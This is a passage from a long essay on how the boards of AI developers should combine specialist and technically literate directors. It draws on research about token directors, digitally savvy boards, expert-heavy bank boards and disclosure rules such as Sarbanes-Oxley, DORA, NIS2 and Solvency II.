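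This is worrying for a board with one specialist. In the release decision, the useful fact is the line about single attempts. Only the specialist is likely to understand it, and being recognized as the expert may not be enough to make them mention it. An expert who takes up other people's points could be very useful to a literate director who has noticed something odd in the report and isn't sure whether it matters, but eight lay directors would raise few technical points for the expert to take up.

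The murder-mystery experiments, in which announcing expert roles brought out more private clues, don't necessarily conflict with this. Every member of those groups had a speciality, so the experts may have drawn out one another's clues, and a lone specialist has no fellow expert to do that.

Thomas-Hunt, Ogden and Neale also compared socially isolated members with well-connected ones. The isolated members participated more in the discussion and emphasised more of what only they knew. This improved their colleagues' opinion of them, whereas connected members who did the same lost favour. An outsider may have less to lose by saying something new, although Kanter treated isolation as a handicap. That freedom may not last on a board, because directors have to work with the same people for years and some boards shun members who have challenged managers.

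### Which pressures on tokens still apply

Visibility, the first pressure Kanter described, clearly applies to a lone specialist. The company has probably announced the appointment, and colleagues will look at the specialist whenever AI safety comes up. If the specialist raises a false alarm, the others may grow warier of technical objections in general.

A lone technical expert is also confined to a role, perhaps more so than a lone woman. *Your Next Board Member Should Be a Geek*, published in strategy+business, criticises boards that bring in one person "to stand for the full technological field". It divides that field into four areas, including cybersecurity and large companies' IT systems, and warns that few experts on those IT systems could advise on building a new digital business. An AI company's board makes the same mistake if it relies on one machine-learning researcher for biology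 and security as well.

Kanter also thought that the presence of a token leads the majority to exaggerate what its members have in common. It is harder to tell whether this happens when the token is a specialist. Directors who describe their business as judgment and not expertise, as one did in the cybersecurity interviews, may be setting themselves apart from specialists in this way.

The main difference is how readily colleagues believe the lone member, which for a specialist probably depends on the conclusion. If the specialist approves the release, the opinion suits management and lay directors have no obvious reason to question it, but if the specialist objects, management has a strong reason to argue. The board could trust the same person too much at one meeting and outvote them at the next.

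Adding a second technical specialist to a board therefore serves a different purpose from adding a second and third woman, which should lead colleagues to take each woman more seriously. The second specialist can explain where the first is wrong, and that should sometimes lead colleagues to take the first less seriously.

Numbers and expertise may also matter separately. *Do women directors contribute to R&D?*, a study of Italian high-tech companies, links women directors to higher research spending only where they had reached a critical mass. It also finds a link between spending and the women's "expert power", with more of one going with more of the other. However, research spending has little to do with overseeing safety, and the result concerns women who are experts, not experts in general.

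### Three "digitally savvy" directors

The most direct evidence on technical knowledge comes from MIT's Center for Information Systems Research, whose researchers published an analysis in 2019 of boards at American listed companies with more than $1 billion in revenue. They defined digital savvy as an understanding, gained through experience and education, of how emerging technologies will affect businesses' success over the next decade. They used machine learning to search directors' biographies for 275 words and phrases that they took as signs of it.

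Relihan, in *The one thing missing from your board of directors*, reports that 295 of the 1,233 companies sampled had three or more savvy directors. Compared with the others, those companies had 17% higher profit margins, 38% higher revenue growth, 34% higher return on assets and 34% higher growth in stock market value. These differences are relative, so if revenue at the other companies grew by 5% a year, 38% higher growth would be 6.9%. According to MIT Sloan's announcement (2019), companies with one savvy director performed about as well as those with two, and the effect became statistically significant only at three.

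One board chair explained to the researchers why this might be. The chair said the first savvy director changed little. "When we had two, they talked mostly to each other", but with three, "digital became part of every board conversation". This is plausible, since specialists may find each other easier to talk to than the other directors. Other research, summarised by Washington University in St. Louis, found that less expert members of work groups didn't always benefit from the advice of more expert colleagues. But the chair's account is one person's recollection, and it differs from the interviews with women directors, in which a second woman was already a real help.

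The statistics are weaker evidence of a threshold at three than they look. If company performance improved a little with every savvy director, the effect of one or two could be too small to tell from chance, and the effect of three or more large enough to detect. A result that is significant at three but not at two therefore doesn't establish a threshold. The researchers would need to show that going from two savvy directors to three improved performance more than each earlier step did.

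The number three was also already familiar. In a footnote, *It Pays to Have a Digitally Savvy Board*, the original article in MIT Sloan Management Review, mentions that several female directors had called three a magic number for women on boards too, and cites the 2006 study by Kramer and colleagues. This doesn't mean that the researchers took their threshold from the work on women, but a number people already expect needs a stricter test.

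Two years later the research on digital savvy turned to executives. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Only 7% of larger companies have digitally savvy executive teams* (2021) reports that companies did much better when more than half of the top managers were savvy. It also reports that profit margins and revenue growth rose with the savvy share, which looks more like a gradual effect than a threshold. Executives may work differently from directors because they run the company every day, but the rule of three evidently does not hold for both groups.

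### The 2024 repeat

The researchers repeated the board analysis in 2024, with 2,788 companies and the biographies of 28,779 directors. Woerner published the results in *Digitally Savvy Boards* in 2025. By the original standard, the share of savvy boards had risen from 24% to 72%, and the researchers found no statistically significant link between having a savvy board and better company performance.

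Woerner interprets this as progress. Digital knowledge had become so common that it no longer gave any company an advantage. That could well be right, and three savvy directors might still improve a board's discussions. But the same result would appear if savvy directors had never caused the better performance. The jump to 72% may also partly reflect a change in how people write biographies. Once every company wanted to look digital, directors had good reason to mention digital experience they would previously have left out.

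The researchers then replaced the keywords with 162 terms covering newer technologies, including many kinds of AI. Under this standard, 26% of boards qualified. Their companies averaged a return on equity (profit as a percentage of what shareholders have invested) 10.9 percentage points above their industry's average, while companies with other boards were 3.8 points below it.

These two figures are close to being a single finding. If 26% of companies are 10.9 points above average, the other 74% must be about 3.8 points below it (0.26 × 10.9 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 3.8). The gap between the two groups is 14.7 points, which is very large for something as remote from daily business as the make-up of a board, and suggests that the companies differed in other ways as well.

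The researchers had a sensible reason to update the keywords, since technology had moved on. They also reported an advantage on different measures, which were profit margins, revenue growth, return on assets and growth in stock market value in 2019, and return on equity and total stock market value in 2025. Woerner told Overby (2025), in *The Secrets of AI Savvy Boards*, that different measures made sense because it was still unclear where companies would get value from AI. Even so, changing both the definition and the measures after finding nothing gives researchers extra chances to find a link by luck.

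### Was three tested again?

The 2025 analysis did not retest the threshold. Woerner applied "the three-or-more savvy directors principle from 2019" to the new keywords and compared the boards that qualified with all the others, so boards with zero, one or two AI-savvy directors were in the same group.

Suppose each savvy director added three points to return on equity, and the third added no more than the others. If there were equal numbers of boards with zero, one, two, three, four and five savvy directors, the boards with zero to two would average one and gain three points, while those with three to five would average four and gain 12 points. A researcher who divided the boards at three would find a gap of nine points, but one who divided them at two or four would also find a large gap.

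### Biographies, company size and profits

A company's success could also explain why it has savvy directors. Prosperous companies can attract people whom every board wants, and they have more technology projects to mention in directors' biographies. The coffee chain Dunkin' was one of the 295 companies in the 2019 group. Relihan reports that its mobile app, launched in 2012, brought in almost $500 million of sales in 2016. Perhaps savvy directors encouraged the app, but a company with a successful app would also find it easier to recruit them. In the 2024 study, the biographies and the financial results both came from between early 2021 and early 2024, so it is hard to tell whether the savvy directors or the success came first.

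Company size is another possible explanation. The companies with AI-savvy boards were worth $15.5 billion more than their industry's average, and Woerner acknowledged to Overby that large companies have more resources to put into AI. Large companies also tend to have large boards, which are more likely to include three savvy directors, so a threshold of three would favor large companies even if savviness had no effect. If each director independently had a 20% chance of counting as savvy, a board of eight would have at least three savvy directors about 20% of the time, and a board of twelve about 44% of the time.

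Comparing companies with others in their industry removes some of these differences, but perhaps not enough. NACD reports that 57% of information-industry boards in the 2019 study were savvy, compared with 29% in manufacturing. But a category as broad as "information" can include both a newspaper publisher and a software company.

Keywords also can't measure how well a director understands a subject. An investor who has backed several AI companies might have a biography full of the right terms yet be unable to follow a safety report. At an AI developer, nearly every director's biography would mention AI, so the method would probably rate the whole board as savvy.

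A comparison with the MSCI report suggests that "savvy" sets a much lower bar than "specialist". Tufford and colleagues found that only 25% of their companies had at least one AI expert on the board in mid-2025, and that 2% of directors were experts. For 26% of the American boards to have three or more savvy directors, at least 7 or 8% of directors had to be savvy. The samples and counting methods differ. For example, Axios' *AI gaps in the boardroom are becoming a reputational risk* (2026) cites a report that found AI-related expertise on only 13% of S&P 500 boards. But if the MIT threshold means anything for an AI developer, it is probably about directors who are literate in business uses of technology, rather than specialists.

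Those uses can conflict with safety. MIT Sloan explains that savvy directors look at the risk of not doing something new, while others assess the risk of the project itself. This may be good advice for a coffee chain that is slow to build an app, but it favours release when a board votes on a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. Financial returns would reward the same tendency, because a company that releases a risky model without bad consequences will look better than one that waits.

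Some later accounts of the research are more confident than its design allows. The researchers found that AI-savvy boards and better company performance went together, but they have not shown that one caused the other. Yet Weill, Woerner and Banner write in *AI-Savvy Boards Drive Superior Performance* that AI-savvy boards "gave their companies a significant performance edge", and Axios calls such a board a major competitive advantage.

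### An ally and a questioner

The MIT studies don't establish that three is the right number of technically knowledgeable directors, and the research on women directors can't establish it either. Broome and colleagues found limited support for critical mass theory even for women and ethnic minorities, and a specialist starts with more credibility on technical questions than many of those directors had.

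The research on minorities is more useful for showing what a specialist's colleagues need to do. A specialist whose objection management rejects is much like any lone dissenter and needs an ally. Asch's experiments suggest that one ally makes a large difference, but on a board the ally has to understand the objection well enough to defend it after the head of safety has replied. When the specialist approves, the board needs someone who can question the specialist and tell whether they have really checked.

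One colleague could do both jobs, and on many questions a technically literate director could be that colleague. But finding a flaw the specialist missed would probably take another specialist. The answer therefore depends on which failure a company fears more, and a rule based on the number of people, regardless of what each one knows, can't settle it.

Woerner, whose research did much to link the rule of three to technology, doesn't treat three directors as enough for AI. Woerner told Overby that keeping up with AI is a job for the entire board and "can't just be two or three people staying on top of it". Woerner was talking mainly about getting business value from AI, but the case for wide literacy is at least as strong when directors have to judge whether a model is safe to release.

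## Can a board have too many specialists?

If a second specialist can catch what the first one missed, a third might catch what both missed, and a company might keep adding specialists until they fill most of the nine seats. Researchers can study what happens when experts fill a board by comparing how often small American banks fail, since many have several career bankers on their boards and others have few.

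### Bankers on bank boards

In *When experts become liabilities* (2016), Almandoz and Tilcsik followed 1,307 American community banks from 1996 to 2012, a period that included two recessions. They counted each board's domain experts, meaning directors whose main professional experience is in the company's own industry, in this case banking.

Across all the banks, the share of bankers on the board had no clear relationship with survival. But among banks facing a lot of uncertainty, those with a higher share of bankers were more likely to fail.

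The researchers looked for three conditions that should make a bank's decisions harder: rapid growth in assets, intense local competition, and lending in unusual markets, where borrowers differ so much that experience with ordinary loans is a poor guide. According to IESE Insight's *Listen to the non-experts*, from the business school where Almandoz teaches, the board's make-up generally made no difference to banks that kept to a steady, low-risk course.

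A board full of bankers might lack variety, so Almandoz and Tilcsik adjusted for the mix of professions. They explain the difference between variety and the number of experts in LSE Business Review's *Experts on corporate boards* (2016). A board of five bankers, three lawyers and two physicians is as varied as one of two bankers, five lawyers and three physicians, but it has more than twice as many domain experts. A bank planning a risky expansion might also recruit bankers to oversee it, and the expansion, rather than the bankers, could then ruin the bank. They therefore also adjusted for some banks being more inclined than others to fill their boards with bankers, though no adjustment of this kind is perfect.

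Their summary gives the direction of the effect but not its size, so it is hard to turn the finding into advice. Suppose one bank in 200 fails in a given year, and a banker-heavy board raises that risk by half. The risk would still be under 1%, and a company might accept it if the extra experts were useful in other ways.

Most of the boards had at least two bankers among about ten directors, so the study provides little evidence about boards with no experts. Almandoz and Tilcsik recommend balancing experts with people from other professions, not avoiding experts.

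### Why more experts might do harm

Almandoz and Tilcsik also interviewed 73 chief executives, directors, regulators and consultants, and drew three possible causes from what they heard.

One problem is fixed habits of thought, which psychologists call cognitive entrenchment. People who have done a job for decades know it well, but they find it harder to change course when conditions change. Interviewees said bankers brought "baggage" from earlier jobs that kept them from looking at a situation "with fresh eyes". Sitting among other bankers tends to strengthen these habits.

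Another problem is overconfidence. Some bankers believed that almost every deal was doable for someone who knew how to structure it. One said that a banker sometimes makes a loan the market won't make, "because you know better". Directors from other professions often wanted a fuller explanation before they agreed. Experts may also feel they have to live up to their reputation, and so hide gaps in their knowledge that they should admit.

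The last is suppressed disagreement. Authority bias can make lay directors defer to a single expert, and a large group of experts is even harder to contradict. The experts may not contradict one another either. One chief executive said that directors on boards with many experts respect each other's egos and "won't really call each other out". Another, whose board had only a few bankers, said that nobody there was afraid to object, because they weren't going to offend anyone with "massive banking experience".

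These explanations are plausible, but the researchers tested only the prediction they drew from them, so something else could have produced the same pattern. The idea that experts cope badly with uncertainty has some separate support. *Opening the Black Box of Upper Echelons*, which used the financial crisis as a natural experiment, found that financial experts processed information worse than non-experts when conditions were uncertain.

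### Banks where more knowledge helped

Other research on banks suggests the opposite. Hau, Radach and Thum (2024), in *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?*, revisit an earlier study by Hau and Thum, which found that among 29 large German banks, those with more competent supervisory boards lost less on average in the crisis of 2007 and 2008. Some of the worst results came from public-sector banks whose directors often didn't understand complex financial products. Mateus and co-authors found that among 72 listed European banks, those that did better in the crisis had more banking experts as supervisory directors. Hau and colleagues list many later studies, most of which link competence to better results, but accept that this isn't direct evidence of cause.

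Both sets of findings could be right. Many of the German public banks' boards had too little knowledge, while most of the American community banks' boards already had two bankers. Adding expertise may help a great deal when a board has almost none, but may do harm when it takes the board from two experts to six.

The German researchers also measured something closer to literacy than to the number of experts. They gave each director a point for each of 14 biographical items covering education, finance and management, then averaged the points across the board. A board of nine with one director who scores 14 and eight who score 2 would average 3.3, well below a board where everyone scores 6. So a bank could not earn a high score by recruiting one outstanding director. Hau and colleagues conclude that individuals can no longer supervise a modern bank comprehensively alone.

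In a study of 479 American banks, Fernandes and Fich found that directors' internal experience, which seems to mean time spent on the bank's own board, was associated with better results in the financial crisis. Experience from elsewhere had no clear link to results. If the same holds for AI companies, a lay director who stays for years and studies the company's safety reports could become more useful than their biography suggests.

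### Directors with something in common

Since 2010, American listed companies have had to explain in their proxy statements why each director is suitable. *Director Skill Sets* (Adams, Akyol and Verwijmeren, 2018) uses keywords to identify 20 skills in these explanations, such as law, marketing, technology and risk management. It covers 1,031 companies between 2010 and 2013, excluding financial firms and utilities. The typical board had nine members and ten different skills, and the average director had about three skills.

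Tobin's Q, the ratio of a company's market value to the book value of its assets, was about 2.4% lower at companies whose boards had about three more skills than average. Knyazeva, Knyazeva and Raheja (2012) also found lower value at companies whose directors differed more in expertise and incentives.

Adams and colleagues suspect that the directors lacked common ground. A lawyer and a former chief executive can complement each other, but they approach problems differently and may not follow each other's reasoning. To measure this, the researchers calculated 1 − Σ*p*², where *p* is each type of skill's share of all the skills on the board. This Blau index is zero if every director has the same single skill and approaches one as the skills are spread more evenly over more types. Companies with higher scores tended to have lower valuations.

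The index shows what literacy could add to the nine-member board. Suppose each director has one skill, all nine skills are different, and one of them is AI. Each skill makes up a ninth of the total, so the index is 1 − 9 × (1/9)², or 0.89. Now suppose the other eight directors learn enough about AI for it to count as a second skill. The total rises to 17 skills, nine of them in AI, and the index falls to 0.69. The board still has the lawyer and the accountant, but everyone now has a subject in common. When the specialist says that one attempt per task is too few, the lawyer can ask what a fair number would be.

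When a board adds a separate specialist for each new subject, such as AI, biology and cybersecurity, it gains knowledge overall, but it may have no two directors who can check each other's work.

These skill data reflect what companies chose to write about their directors. Poor results might also lead to varied boards, because struggling companies may look for more varied advice. Adams and colleagues tried to rule this out using factors that should affect recruitment but not performance, such as whether the company was near a major airport. This again linked varied boards to lower company value, but the implied drop was 32%, which they call "clearly too large". They also found that share prices did 0.96 percentage points better when a departing director was the only one with a particular skill than when other directors left, but this result was only weakly significant.

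Adams and colleagues reported in an earlier draft that boards with more common ground held fewer meetings, which they took as a sign of easier communication. It could also mean that directors who think alike have less to argue about, a concern Almandoz and Tilcsik raised about banks.

Taken literally, the index would favour a board of nine AI researchers, which would score zero. The bank study is a strong reason not to build such a board. Directors from different careers can learn the same subject, and a retired judge who has learned to read a safety report still thinks like a judge. Shared knowledge and varied careers together seem to offer much of the benefit of common ground with less risk of groupthink, although neither study tested that combination.

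### Are AI specialists like bankers?

An AI developer resembles the banks that got into trouble. It is growing quickly, its competitors are close behind, and customers use its product in ways nobody has seen before. In a passage quoted by the accountants' newspaper The Trusted Professional, Almandoz and Tilcsik wrote that experts' overconfidence is "especially severe" in novel or ambiguous conditions.

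AI specialists also come from a small field. Three who learned testing at the same few laboratories might all think that one attempt per task is normal and fail to question it when they read the appendix. Their agreement would then be worth much less than three independent opinions. They may also overlook the same dangers, for instance by concentrating on biological weapons and giving little thought to fraud.

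Friendships are a problem too. A specialist may find it awkward to ask the head of safety the same question a third time if that person is a former student or flatmate. Time describes a study of Broadway musical companies by Uzzi and Spiro and concludes that too much familiarity among members harms a board, as do too many loners. Shared investments can cause a similar problem. If all the specialists own shares in AI companies, they may all gain when investors are excited about the next model, even if none of them has a stake in this developer.

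A good objection to comparing them with bankers is that bankers are experts in making loans, which is the business the bank wants to expand. When bankers were overconfident, they lent too much. An AI safety researcher may instead be an expert in how the product goes wrong, perhaps after years of finding dangerous behaviour that the developers missed. Overconfidence in that expertise might lead a board to hold back a safe model. That would be costly, but it's a different failure from the one the bank study found.

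The objection applies to some specialists but not others. Someone who has spent a career making models more capable is much like a banker, and may believe every safety problem is fixable, as some bankers believed every deal was doable. A company can choose which sort of specialist to appoint to its board, and management may prefer the optimistic sort.

Even if the specialists are safety researchers, the objection addresses only one of the three causes. A researcher can be overcautious about AI in general and still trust a familiar test too much. Lay directors will also find four worried experts as hard to contradict as four optimistic ones. Choosing specialists who disagree, such as one who builds models and one who tries to break them, would help as long as the other directors can follow the argument.

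Medical devices offer a closer comparison in one respect, because surgeons know the product but have not usually made their careers selling it. *Is There a Doctor in the House?* (Katila, Thatchenkery and colleagues, 2017) studied 231 young companies that made surgical instruments. Surgeons helped innovation in some roles and blocked it in others. In an abstract of the research, Christensen, Katila and colleagues report that surgeons were particularly helpful on the board and especially likely to get in the way as chief executives. This suggests that experts do more good when they question a plan than when they run it. STVP's *What's the Sweet Spot for Experts?* (2024), from a Stanford entrepreneurship programme, puts the best share of experts in a team at about 40%, or three to four people out of nine. But innovation is a different goal from safety, and that figure is at most a rough guide.

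The bank study has its own limits as a guide to AI companies. Bennett, Puri and Soto (2024) found that community bank boards are smaller than those of large listed banks, have a higher share of insiders, and meet monthly for about two hours. An AI developer's outside directors would probably meet less often and know less about the business, so they may need more expertise. An AI developer could also release a dangerous model, harm many people outside the company and remain profitable, whereas a bank that takes bad risks may fail.

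### What another seat costs

A company that wants more specialists can add board seats or replace some directors. Shapira and Nili list oversized boards among the dangers of appointing a specialist for every new concern. Adams and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Yermack that found higher market valuations at companies with small boards.

A larger board has less time for each member. In a two-hour discussion, nine directors could each speak for about 13 minutes, but twelve would have only ten. Members also take longer to get to know one another, since nine people form 36 pairs and twelve form 66. A larger board also makes it easier to free-ride, leaving the work to others while sharing the credit. A 200-page safety report takes a whole weekend to read, and a director may reasonably hope that one of the eleven others will read the appendix. If the three new members are specialists, the director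 will expect them to read it.

The new directors also vote on everything else, and some specialists say little outside their own field. In 2015 Credit Suisse's board included Sebastian Thrun, whom the journalist Dirk Schütz called "a luminary for self-driving cars but hardly for ailing balance sheets". Hau and colleagues quote the remark in their account of the bank's downfall. The bank's crisis came in 2023, so it would be unfair to blame it on one appointment, but the example shows that a distinguished AI expert may be little help with a bank's main problem.

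Replacing directors with specialists keeps the board small but loses what the departing directors knew. Sepe and Whitehead (2022) found that banks with lawyers on their boards took more risk in ordinary times and less when a crisis arose, and were worth more. They attribute this to lawyers' training in analysing opposing points of view. An AI developer that gave its only lawyer's seat to a fourth AI researcher might lose the person best able to judge a dispute between the other three.

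A company can reduce these drawbacks by looking for specialists who have a second skill, such as a safety researcher who has also managed a large budget. The average director in the skills study had about three skills, so asking for two isn't unreasonable. But each extra requirement shrinks an already small pool of candidates. Teaching the existing directors to follow a safety report takes a lot of their time but doesn't use up a seat.

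## Do laws ask for one named expert or for literacy in every director?

Lawmakers writing rules for accounting, banking, insurance and cybersecurity have already faced the choice between recruiting an expert and teaching every director. American federal law has mostly called for one expert, while EU law has mostly called for every director to learn. American stock exchanges call for both, but only on the audit committee. A rule's existence doesn't prove that it works, but its drafters had to decide what directors should know and who is responsible if they don't.

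### One named expert

After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 407 required the SEC to make listed companies disclose whether their audit committee has at least one financial expert and, if it has none, explain why. A company can therefore obey the law without an expert. But hardly any company wants to print that explanation, and every company in Lowry and colleagues' sample disclosed an expert.

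The SEC defined the expert in rules it adopted in January 2003. The expert must understand accounting principles and financial statements, and be able to assess how those principles apply to estimates and reserves. They must have prepared, audited, analysed or evaluated accounts about as complex as the company's, or have actively supervised people who did. They must also understand internal controls and what an audit committee does.

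The supervision clause makes the definition much wider. The SEC loosened its first draft after companies complained that too few people would qualify. A former chief executive who oversaw a finance department can now count as the expert. The equivalent at an AI developer would be someone who once managed a research laboratory. That person might notice the line about single attempts, but might also have gone ten years without reading an appendix.

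The SEC also worried that candidates would refuse a title that made them easier to sue, so it added a safe harbour. Under this clause, being named the audit committee's expert does not make someone an "expert" for any other legal purpose, or give them greater duties or liability than they would have had without the title. The title also does not reduce the duties of anyone else on the committee or the board.

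Under the last part, the former finance minister on the nine-member board could not defend a careless vote by pointing to the specialist's title. But the minister deferred because the specialist knew more, and the clause doesn't change that. The safe harbour covers the specialist's title but not the knowledge behind it, so it is narrower than a nervous candidate might hope. The Delaware judge in the Emerging Communications case looked at what a director actually knew.

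The rule for banks is firmer, because a company can't simply explain why it has no expert. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires the parent companies of large American banks to have a risk committee with at least one expert in identifying, assessing and managing the risks of large, complex firms. A 2018 amendment limited this requirement to companies with at least $50 billion in assets.

Silicon Valley Bank's parent was well above that size when the bank failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's review the following month found that management had not given the full board adequate information about the bank's risks, and the board had not held management accountable for them. The failure shows that a legal duty to seat an expert doesn't make managers tell the board what it needs to know, though a single case is little evidence of how well the rule works in general.

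### Knowledge in every director

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial companies since January 2025, takes a different approach. Article 5 makes a company's management body, roughly its board, ultimately responsible for the risks of its computer systems. Members must "actively keep up to date with sufficient knowledge and skills" to understand and assess those risks, partly through regular training. Because this duty falls on the members themselves, a bank can't meet it by recruiting one expert engineer.

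A second EU law, the NIS2 directive, covers cybersecurity in sectors such as energy, health and digital infrastructure. Under Article 20, boards must approve and oversee their company's security measures, and national law must allow board members to be held liable if the company breaks the rules on those measures. Board members must also take training so they can identify risks and assess how the company manages them. Each country had to write the directive into its own law, and many missed the October 2024 deadline.

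NIS2 is the weaker model for an AI developer because it requires directors to attend training but not to acquire the knowledge the training is meant to provide. A director could complete an excellent course and still not know enough to ask the head of safety a follow-up question.

New York's financial regulator set a looser requirement. Lowry and colleagues quote its 2023 rules, which require boards to have "sufficient understanding of cybersecurity-related matters to exercise oversight" and let them use advisers for this. The requirement applies to the board as a whole, so one knowledgeable member might satisfy it.

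Insurance law comes closest to requiring technically literate directors. European insurers must hold enough capital to survive a very bad year. An insurer can calculate the amount with a standard formula or, if its supervisor agrees, with its own model. Managers have a reason to prefer a model that makes the business look safe, because the company can then hold less capital.

Under the EU's Solvency II rules, directors of an insurer that uses its own model must be able to demonstrate an overall understanding of it if the supervisor asks, though they aren't expected to rebuild it or check the arithmetic. Under the detailed 2015 regulation, this understanding includes how the model is built and fits the business, which risks it covers and leaves out, the general method behind its calculations, and its limitations.

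This standard would be demanding but achievable for the imagined safety report. Each of the nine directors would have to explain what the biological-weapons test measured, which dangers it didn't cover and how far to trust the score. To explain the limitations, a director would have to know that the researchers gave the model one attempt at each task. Unlike training requirements, the rule also lets someone outside the company ask a director to explain. Without that person, a board would have to judge its own literacy, and the non-expert directors in the cybersecurity study rated themselves generously.

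### The Centro directors

An Australian court has gone furthest in saying what every director must understand personally, in a case about Centro, which had borrowed heavily to buy shopping centres in Australia and the United States. Centro's 2007 accounts listed about A$1.5 billion of debt as long-term when it was due within a year. A sister company, Centro Retail, made the same mistake with about A$500 million. Centro's accounts also failed to disclose that it had guaranteed US$1.75 billion of an associated company's short-term debt. When credit became scarce later that year, it became very important which debts were due soon.

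The regulator sued seven directors and the chief financial officer in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Healey* (2011). The directors had a sympathetic defence because the board papers were enormous, and their competent finance staff, their audit committee and a large accounting firm, PwC, had all missed the errors.

Justice John Middleton ruled that this was not enough. Directors may delegate the preparation of the accounts, but each one has to read and understand them, and take a "diligent and intelligent interest" in them, before approving them. These directors already knew about the debts and the guarantees, so if they had read the accounts with that in mind, they would have had reason to ask why the figures didn't match. If there was too much paper to read, they could have asked for less, because a board can control what it receives.

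The penalties were light. The court fined the chief executive A$30,000 and banned the chief financial officer from managing companies for two years. It declared that the six non-executive directors had broken the law but did not punish them further.

In the Delaware case, ignorance helped some directors escape damages. Under Middleton's ruling, ignorance is no protection, because a director who doesn't understand the accounts has already failed in a duty.

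The ruling wouldn't apply directly to a safety report, however. Australian law required the directors to approve the accounts, while a developer's directors may have no legal duty to approve a safety report. Middleton also relied on the point being simple. Any director can learn in a minute that a debt due within a year is a current liability. It is harder to judge whether one attempt per task is a fair test of a model. A court following Middleton might well forgive a lay director for not knowing that, but would probably be less forgiving of one who hadn't opened the report.

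### Literate members and one expert

The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq adopted the mixed design for audit committees in 1999, two years before Enron went bankrupt. Both exchanges generally require at least three members. On the New York exchange, every member must be financially literate or become so within a reasonable time, and at least one must have expertise in accounting or financial management. The company's board decides what counts as literacy and expertise. Nasdaq is more specific. Every member must be able to read and understand a balance sheet, an income statement and a cash flow statement, and at least one must also have a background that makes them financially sophisticated, which can include having been a chief executive.

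The rule gives directors time to learn, at least in New York, and requires the knowledge only of committee members. An AI developer could likewise give new members of its safety committee a year to become literate and expect less of the four directors who don't serve on it.

Enron's audit committee, which included an accounting professor and a chartered accountant, would probably have met the rule's requirements. The rule sets a minimum for what members know but doesn't ensure that they use that knowledge.

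In *Navigating knowledge and ignorance in the boardroom*, Couchoux (2024) used interviews with 21 audit committee members of Canadian companies to study how people on such committees behave. Canadian rules require every member to be financially literate but do not require an expert. Lowry and colleagues note that all the committees in the study had at least one expert, so in practice they were mixed.

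Couchoux identifies three ways the members oversaw the accounts. "Observing" members left accounting questions largely alone and concentrated on plans and the use of resources. "Inspecting" members spent a lot of time checking whether the company's financial disclosures were accurate and followed the rules. "Storytelling" members wanted the reports to be clear to shareholders. According to a summary by the Sprott School of Business, where Couchoux teaches, members tended to adopt the style that fitted their earlier careers, although some combined styles. Lowry and colleagues describe the members as choosing complementary roles according to how much financial expertise they had compared with the others.

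This division of labour could work well on a safety committee. A specialist would inspect the appendix and find that the model had only one attempt at each task. A storytelling member would get at the same flaw by asking why the summary reports "below the threshold" without giving the number of attempts. An observing member might ask whether the safety team has enough staff and computing power to run a better test.

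But the members who observed also left the accounting to somebody else. In *Why do some organizations' boards fail?* (2024), an article for general readers, Couchoux reports that some directors with impressive credentials didn't feel like experts and deferred to colleagues who seemed to know more. Directors often put good relations ahead of challenging questions, and many followed the chair's example. Some prepared for a few hours and others for days, since no rule sets how long they should prepare.

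So deference doesn't disappear once every director is literate. It seems to depend partly on how a director compares with the others, and one who can read a balance sheet may still feel like a beginner beside an accountant. The gap between a literate director and an AI researcher is probably wider. Couchoux relied on what 21 people said about themselves and did not measure which style caught more errors. The Sprott summary leaves open whether a mixture of styles helps a committee examine more issues or causes hidden conflict.

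A company that wants directors to use their technical literacy could do more than the exchanges require. For example, a chair could ask each member of the safety committee to raise a question about the report before the specialist speaks, which would make it harder for anyone to leave the reading to the specialist.

### The cybersecurity rule that the SEC dropped

In March 2022 the SEC proposed extending part of the accounting model to cybersecurity. A listed company would have had to name any director with expertise in the subject and describe that expertise. The commission did not define expertise, but it listed things to consider, such as past jobs in security, degrees and professional certificates. It also copied the safe harbour from the accounting rules, so that being named would not increase a director's liability.

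The proposal was milder than section 407, because a company without an expert would not have had to explain why. Critics replied that it would pressure companies to recruit one anyway, as had happened with financial experts. They said there weren't enough qualified people, and smaller companies would struggle most to compete for them. They also argued that cybersecurity was not so different from the other risks that directors oversee without technical training. Supporters answered that investors need to know what a board understands before they can judge whether the company is managing the risk.

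The commission dropped the requirement from its final rules in July 2023. It trusted directors' broader skills and had been persuaded that designing and running good security is mostly managers' work. A company can still describe a director's expertise if it considers that expertise important.

The final rules do require companies to describe the relevant expertise of the managers who handle cybersecurity. Shareholders can therefore find out whether the security chief is qualified, but not necessarily whether any director could recognize the chief's mistakes. Requiring only the first disclosure makes sense only if directors need no expertise to check the chief's work, and the experts in the cybersecurity interviews disputed that.

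A similar proposal for AI would face the same objections, and the complaint about scarcity would be stronger.

### Why accounting is easier

The SEC could define a financial expert because accounting has settled standards. Two audit committee members who disagree about when a debt counts as current can look it up, while two AI specialists who disagree about how many attempts a model should get have research papers and their own experience but no rulebook that both must follow. Literacy is also easier to define when there is a standard set of documents to read, such as the three financial statements Nasdaq names. There is no agreed equivalent yet for an AI safety report.

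Accounting also has many qualified people and a licence that identifies them. Fourteen of Couchoux's 21 interviewees were chartered professional accountants. AI safety has no such licence, so each company would decide who counts as a specialist, and some would be tempted to set a low standard.

The third advantage is the outside audit. Listed companies must have independent accountants check their annual accounts, which gives an audit committee a second opinion before it approves them. An audit is no guarantee, since the auditors missed the problem at Centro and approved the accounts at Enron. But AI developers are only now starting to hire auditors for model safety.

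These differences make it risky to assign a technical subject to the audit committee on the grounds that its members are used to oversight. Many companies have done this with cybersecurity, although financial experts are rarely also security experts. Lowry and colleagues cite a survey in which 577 American directors rated their boards' effectiveness at 19 responsibilities, and cybersecurity came last. Couchoux also questions whether audit committees should oversee so many different things.

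### What AI developers' directors must know

As of December 2026, no rule in force in the United States or the EU requires the directors of an AI developer to understand AI. No law or public commitment requires such a company to appoint a specialist director, train its other directors in model safety, or say whether it has done either.

Some rules come close to requiring one or the other. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including their internal governance. They must also set up a channel for anonymous warnings from staff and share those warnings with officers and directors at least once a quarter. Directors may not understand a warning about a flawed test, however. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, required companies to make sure that staff who work with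 AI systems understand them well enough, but it did not mention directors. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models calls for developers to make someone clearly responsible for overseeing the gravest risks, such as a board committee, but it doesn't specify what the committee's members must know.

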